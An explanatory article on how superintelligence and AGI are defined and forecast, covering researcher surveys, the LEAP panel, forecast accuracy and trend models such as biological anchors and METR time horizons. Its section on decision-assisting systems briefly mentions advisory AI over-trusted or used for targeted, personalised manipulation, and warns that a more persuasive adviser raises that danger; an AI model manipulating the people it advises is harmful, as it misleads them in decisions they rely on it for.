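# When superintelligence might arrive, and how AI might stay bounded

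## What counts as superintelligence, and what counts as bounded AI

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of human mental work about as well as skilled people. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete goal of many of the largest AI organisations within a decade. Forecasters try to predict when both will arrive.

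AI may also stay bounded, meaning that its range of tasks, freedom to act or level of ability stays limited for any reason. Progress could slow, or people could decide to hold AI back. Much of the AI that affects people's everyday lives, such as software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, is far from superintelligent and raises its own ethical problems.

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, points out that writers often use terms for advanced AI interchangeably, and that the choice of term can affect policy and how well laws work.

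### Ability, generality and autonomy

Three properties of an AI system are easy to confuse. Ability is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is how many kinds of task it covers. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing each step.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on "levels of AGI", grade the three separately. Their scale of ability starts at "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, and ends at "superhuman", better than every human. In between, "competent" means the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "expert" the 90th and "exceptional" the 99th. A program's written English is therefore compared only with that of literate, fluent adults.

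A system can be superhuman and still be narrow AI, meaning it is capable in only one domain. Morris and colleagues put the chess engine Stockfish in that class, along with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The table shows approximate placements for both and for three other kinds of system.

| System | Ability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
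| Chess engine | Better than any human | One game | Chooses every move, but only within a game |
| Protein-structure predictor | Better than the top scientists | One kind of prediction | Low: scientists decide what to do with the output |
| Chatbot | Uneven: superhuman at some tasks, weak at others | Wide | Low: responds to a person and affects the world through that person |
| Coding agent | High at software work | Software and the tasks around it | High: carries out long series of actions with little supervision |
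| Hypothetical superintelligence | Far above the best humans | Virtually all mental tasks | Open: anything from answering questions to full independence |

Autonomy is the hardest column to fill in. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the 0-to-5 scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. It rates AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, a 3, because it plays without oversight although people start and stop the games. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 and a Waymo driverless car a 4. Morris and colleagues judge autonomy by how people and machines share the work, and they use protein folding as an example of the second-highest level, whereas the table above lists AlphaFold's autonomy as "low". Neither rating is wrong, because AlphaFold does all of the predicting but leaves the decisions to people.

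Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add a property they call efficacy, the power to change things in a setting that matters. AlphaGo scores higher than a chatbot on autonomy but lower on efficacy, because its moves affect only a game of Go.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision, but definitions vary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Agents have progressed furthest on long projects in coding. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The same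 model can serve as a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, depending on the tools that engineers connect to it.

Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay that argues against building AGI for now, judges an AI system's risk by how many of the three properties it has. An auction-bidding bot has mainly autonomy, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is strong but narrow. The essay treats all of these as the least problematic kinds of AI, systems with two of the properties as riskier, and the combination of all three as the line not to cross.

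### Where AGI ends and superintelligence begins

The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious, but he ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition does not require autonomy, so a machine that only answered questions could qualify.

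Genewein and colleagues set the bar much higher. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and they say it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts' technology because a team with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A system that beat every individual scientist but lost to a whole research field would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. Most forecasts compare AI with individuals.

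The definition of AGI is even less settled. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions before offering their own, under which a "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. AI skills are also uneven, so the first system to reach the median on every task will already be far above it on some. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that the two of them would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

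### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters who want predictions that can be proved right or wrong write their own tests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, uses two, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. A third comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists and proven forecasters whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The rest come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, and the group's later post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

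| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | No human help; feasibility counts, adoption does not |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| AGI (LEAP test) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale; running cost at most five times that of human labour |
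| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project | Must match human coders who work without AI, on 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Make a company prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI | Covers the choice of experiments as well as the coding |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US after three months' preparation |
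| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Stand twice as far above the best humans as they stand above the median professional | At virtually all cognitive tasks |

The milestones in the first two rows look almost identical, but the researchers surveyed predicted they would arrive about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. If the two milestones are the same event, the gap comes from how the questions were worded.

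"Twice as far" in the last row needs a unit. For the parallel case of AI researchers, the AI Futures Project uses standard deviations, a measure of spread within a population. If the best human researcher is 4 standard deviations above the median, the threshold is 8 above the best researcher, or 12 above the median. No human population contains anyone near that level, so the figure extrapolates the scale well beyond the data it is based on.

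The tests can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a company sells an AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on 92% of the tasks in every desk job. It can do the whole job of a software engineer using a modest amount of computing power. But it costs three times as much as a human worker, cannot control a robot, and is poor at judging which experiments are worth running.

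Forecasters could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because their definitions differ. The system passes the LEAP test and counts as an automated coder. It is not a superhuman AI researcher, because choosing experiments is part of research. It also falls short of top-expert-dominating AI, which would have to do all of the tasks in 95% of jobs. This system does 92% of the tasks in every job, so in most offices someone would still have to do the other 8%. It is not high-level machine intelligence either, because it does not meet that definition's price requirement and cannot do tasks that need hands. If the company kept the system for its own use, it would no longer count as AGI under the LEAP test, which requires a commercial product, even though its abilities would be the same.

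### What a timeline is

People in the field use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which a defined milestone is reached, although in conversation they often give just one year. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, and averaged the curves.

Which single year best stands for a distribution depends on its shape. The numbers below are invented.

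| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 14% | 44% |
| 2030 | 10% | 54% |
| 2031 | 8% | 62% |
| 2032 | 6% | 68% |
| 2033–2040 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | – |

The mode, the most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year and give a 70% chance that the milestone won't have been reached by the end of 2028.

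Timelines are usually skewed toward later dates because an arrival date cannot fall before the present but can be almost arbitrarily late. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a strongly skewed forecast in December 2025, since superseded. It gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% only by 2085. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth feeds on itself, the margins of error widen so fast that a median may be of little use for decisions. Someone preparing for an early arrival, for example, needs the 10% date instead.

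Most published timelines are also conditional on some assumption. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Such assumptions can change a forecast considerably. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Dropping the assumption of no slowdown lowers the forecast from 60% to below even odds, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

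The LEAP forecast has a different kind of condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, lower than the 50% that the year alone would suggest.

### Five ways AI could stay bounded

Technical limits would cap how capable AI becomes. Data, computing power or good ideas could run short, and Genewein and colleagues accept that today's methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. But they think AI is unlikely to stall at or near the human level, at least once many copies work together.

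Slow adoption would not limit an AI system's ability, generality or autonomy. Hospitals, courts and firms could take years to use a system that already exists. Economists call this spread diffusion, as distinct from invention. Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their definition of AGI, and Grace and colleagues instruct their survey respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption". By either standard, AGI could exist in a world that looks much like today's.

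Limits by design mostly restrict autonomy. Builders of tool AI choose to make systems that extend what users can do while leaving the important decisions to people. This choice is easy to undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that adding tools or memory to an existing model can make it a very different kind of agent.

A closed setting, such as a board game, is an environment whose possible states, actions and measures of success are fixed in advance. AI that worked well only in closed settings could be superhuman there but of little use in an office, where nobody has written down the rules or agreed on how to measure success.

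Deliberate limits are restrictions that companies or governments impose on what anyone may build or use. *Engineering the future* urges one such limit, asking humanity to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence while developing other AI. Unlike a design choice, which applies to one product, a deliberate limit has to apply to competitors too, and it lasts only as long as people enforce it.

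These routes require different evidence. A record score on a hard benchmark is evidence against a technical limit but has almost no bearing on whether a hospital will buy the system. The prediction that AI will "remain a tool" is ambiguous because it may mean that engineers cannot build anything more, that customers will not want it, or that governments will not allow it.

### Systems that assist decisions

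A decision-assisting system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or advises while a person formally decides. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, and a medical AI that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment. In their terms, the advisory versions work in a "mediated" environment, where they affect the world only through a human.

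A person who receives advice from an AI system is a safeguard only if they check it. The harm such a system can do depends on how much weight people give its output, how many cases it handles and what is at stake in each, none of which requires the system to be highly capable. If a crude scoring program wrongly marks down 2% of applicants and officials follow it, 100,000 applications produce 2,000 wrong decisions. Morris and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill as risks at their lowest level of AI use, where a person fully controls the task. At the next level, where the AI advises on request, they list over-trust and targeted manipulation. Narrow systems are capable enough for both levels.

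Morris and colleagues expect plain errors in carrying out tasks to become less of a problem as systems reach expert level. But a more capable adviser may also be more persuasive, which could make manipulation a greater danger. Keeping AI bounded would not remove these problems. *Engineering the future* argues that AI should remain a tool, but still counts personalised manipulation among the serious threats from tools, and warns against automating judicial and life-and-death decisions.

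## What surveys and forecasting panels predict, and how accurate they have been

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will match people. The results attract wide attention. The first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The respondents know the technology, but few have any training in forecasting.

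### How individual answers become a group forecast

Analysts of AI Impacts surveys draw each respondent's probability curve from three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half are given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimate the probability of reaching the milestone by each.

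The two versions produce different forecasts, although they should produce the same one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the milestone that covers every task, was 17 years in the first version and 34 in the second. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable parameters, which can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the fitted curve sometimes matched two points and was far from the third. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Using curves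 that pass through all three points fixes this but barely changes the group forecast.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years does not work, because a few people enter enormous numbers. When the survey asked how long it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Grace and colleagues therefore average the probabilities for each year, which lets a confident minority pull the result upward. If five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%.

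Adamczewski uses the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. His version gives a 50% chance by 2073, whereas the published figure from the same survey, for tasks alone, is 2047. He would rather nobody quoted a single year, because the respondents disagree so much. For 2048, a quarter put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

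### The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024

Each date below is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 figure for full automation comes from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a forecasting-site question that cites the appendix of the 2023 paper.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
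| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | – |

The last row has no dates because *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announced the 2024 results, gives none for these two milestones. The survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in 2026.

The date researchers predicted for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) noted that the predicted wait had still shortened, from 45 years to 37. The predicted date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey also drew researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

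The sudden drop is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Respondents also gave dates for 32 specific tasks that had appeared in the 2022 questionnaire. Those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had revised the overall forecast by reconsidering what machines could soon do, the task forecasts should have moved more, so a change of mood would explain the pattern better.

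An earlier poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Researchers' forecasts in the 2023 survey returned to the 2040 to 2050 range.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and those who didn't could hold different views. Respondents' backgrounds also matter, because those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did.

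### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" are seventy years apart

In each of the first three surveys, the predicted date for machines doing every occupation came more than sixty years after the date for machines doing every task. These answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. In 2023 the difference was 69 years, several times larger than any change in the tasks date since 2016.

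Grace and colleagues offer several possible causes of the difference. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the occupations question after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. People may also have pictured physical labour when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

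Alternatively, respondents may have considered adoption, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist review of forecasting methods, makes the same mistake by describing full automation as a milestone that requires economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may imagine people preferring humans for a few jobs, such as the priesthood, but the instructions exclude that too.

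No experiment backs any of these explanations. But the gap does show that respondents don't hold a fixed belief about the date of human-level AI that a survey can simply record. Anyone who quotes 2047 without 2116 has picked one of two answers to nearly the same question, and Adamczewski found that the press and other writers report the earlier date far more often.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Like AI researchers, they gave answers that depended heavily on the definition, according to a summary by Hadshar and the institute. They gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a follow-up survey, a larger group of superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as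 deeply. They gave 3.8% when the test was economic growth above 15% in a year.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP panel new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

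In the panel's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

If we include the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, those quartiles become roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

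Because the question is about agreement among panellists, the institute can settle it with a vote instead of testing an AI system in every office job. But the answer then combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panellists' opinions. They could take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or an impressive product could persuade them too soon.

Similar wording had already caused a dispute. In the first wave, in summer 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would write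 25%, but so might someone who saw a one-in-four chance that everybody would choose it. The institute accepted the point, and its *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario. The 2026 question avoids this confusion because panellists estimate the probability of one event, a majority vote.

The same wave included a forecast that will be much easier to check. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups predicted a time horizon of between 3 and 4 hours for the end of 2026, up from the best model's 1.5 hours when the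 survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### How past forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament provides the most careful scoring so far. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams and gave final answers by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. Four of the 38 concern AI progress. Three are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and one is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

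| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts,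 but it did not clearly beat the formula.

More recent misses were also underestimates. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He begins by saying that his own were too slow. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

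That comparison is flawed because the forecasts and the latest score refer to somewhat different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the research group that runs the benchmark corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Some of the jump may come from those corrections, but the score at the end of 2025, before they were made, had already passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026.

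Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a separate survey about that year and found the median forecast roughly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some people who missed on Cybench had relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in scores.

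Revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. According to Todd, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may prove too high.

The largest error concerns mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Respondents to the 2023 survey had put this milestone 27 years away, ten years later than a machine that could wire a new house. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the flow of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, giving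 a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### Which groups came closest

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies expected faster progress than occurred. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen.

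| Group | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Every task: 50% by 2047 (made in 2023) | Decades too slow on open mathematical problems |
| LEAP experts | AGI: median 2050, if it comes this century (2026) | Too slow on most benchmarks |
| Superforecasters | AGI: median 2047, on the same condition (2026) | Slower than experts in 2022 |
| General public | Eight-hour software tasks: 2037 (2026) | Among the slowest |
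| Company leaders | AGI: two to five years away (early 2025) | Too fast, often by months |

AI company leaders have a motive to promise rapid progress because they are raising money, but they also see new models before anyone else. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very fast progress, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The deadlines for those forecasts have not yet passed.

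AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, lists three of the leaders' shorter-term predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. The tracker picks the "loudest" claims and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd is more generous and allows for the delay. The length of the delay is more useful than a hit-or-miss grade to somebody planning a decade ahead.

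Forecasts on the site Metaculus fall between those of the leaders and those of the panels. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, whereas in 2020 their median forecast was 50 years away. The 2033 date was two years later than they had forecast a year earlier. The site's definition of AGI includes robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, but does not require the ability to carry out long projects independently or come up with new scientific ideas.

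Superforecasters have changed their position the most. In 2022 their median date for a system that passed four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. By 2026 they expected slightly faster progress than the experts did on both AGI and time horizons. A ranking based on their old forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to their new ones.

### Do slow benchmark forecasts mean that AGI forecasts are too slow?

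In August 2025 Todd expected AI to take more than four years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, but it came within three points of that in 13 months, roughly a quarter of the forecast time. If LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI shrank by the same factor, its median would move from 2050 to about 2032, though short-range errors may not be a sound guide to long-range ones.

Todd blames the old errors partly on two habits that could well make long-range forecasts of AGI too late as well, if forecasters still have them. He had placed his forecasts between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued. He had also treated equal gains in score as equal progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

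But the missed forecasts are not independent evidence. If one unexpected acceleration raised scores in both mathematics and coding, ten wrong forecasts of those scores should count as little more than one mistake. Benchmarks also tend to cover the work that AI does best, because mathematics and code are easy to mark. LEAP's AGI test requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date AI passes it depends on the occupation where AI is weakest. Rapid progress in proving theorems is weak evidence of how soon AI could do a job such as running a school.

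Forecasts about the economy are the best evidence against correcting only for underestimated benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But they also underestimated the scores, and would have expected scores this high to bring more economic change than they have. A forecaster who raised the predicted scores without also lowering the economic effect expected from them would predict far too much disruption.

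Even so, the economic record is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks. GDP depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, whereas LEAP's definition requires only that a capable product be on sale at a tolerable price. Revenue of $100 billion a year is also small compared with the US economy's annual output of more than $30 trillion, so a useful technology could grow very fast without yet showing up in national statistics.

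The 2022 tournament offers little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe. The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks to humanity were all close to zero. Nardo (2026) adds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with strong records on AI earned them on technical questions, often by taking trend lines seriously, and did much worse on politics and culture.

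The case for earlier dates is therefore strong for milestones that resemble the benchmarks, such as automated programming or mathematical research. For AGI as LEAP defines it, the record suggests that the 2050 median is more likely too late than too early, but there is no sound basis for dividing the wait by four. The panel also made that forecast in May 2026, four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, a kind of result that researchers had expected to be decades away.

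## Forecasts built from trends and models

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose something measurable that should rise as AI improves, such as computing power, and fit a curve to its past growth. Then they decide what level would mark the milestone and find the year when the curve reaches it. They can use a range of values for each uncertain number to get a probability distribution over years.

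Anyone who doubts the resulting date can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. Judgement still matters, especially in choosing the level.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known early model of this kind as a draft report in 2020. She wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive. By this she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her forecast on the computation needed to train such a system, which she estimated from biology because nobody had trained one.

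Cotra used six anchors to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The lowest, about 10^24 operations, was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. She assumed that a brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and people live through about 10^9 seconds by their early thirties. The highest anchor, about 10^41, was the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Most of the four in between were estimates of how much training a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need. She weighted the anchors, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, training methods would improve and companies would raise their spending. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the chance that somebody could afford a large enough training run by then.

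Her median was about 2050. The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the median depended heavily on the weights she gave them, which were her own judgement. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she had begun to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, a lower bar than she had pictured before.

More recently, Cotra has based her forecasts on measurements of what models can do. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she had called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a model had already reached about 12 hours. In November she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence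 within a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurements Cotra used come from METR, where she now works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the tasks take humans.

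METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which we can rewrite as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. That makes β about 0.58. To go from succeeding half the time to succeeding four times in five, the model needed tasks about eleven times shorter.

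A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often need less time. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

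### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose the best 50% horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2024, close to the 3.6 minutes that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. By February 2026 the horizon was about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. That is 180 times as long, which takes about 7.5 doublings. Over 23 months, this is about one doubling every three months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 14 times as long as 12 hours. Reaching that length takes 3.8 more doublings, which at three months each gives a date of early 2027. The table repeats the calculation with an 80% success rate and with two slower trends that METR also measured.

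| Doubling time | Month-long task at 50% success | Month-long task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months (March 2024 to February 2026) | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 131 days (METR's fit from 2023 on) | Mid-2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (METR's fit from 2019 on) | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

The dates are almost three years apart, although all of them start from the same model. Both choices matter. Someone who wants an AI to write a throwaway prototype can accept a 50% success rate, but a company handing over a month's work would probably want a rate above 80%.

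The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, redid the calculation allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the top row by less than four months.

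A doubling might also mean less progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings in the example fall in that easy stretch. However, growth did not slow much after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and horizons reached 12 hours a year later, doubling about every 3.3 months.

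### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but it still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of these under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours. The time horizon of a model that passes nearly every task depends on a few of these long ones, so Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

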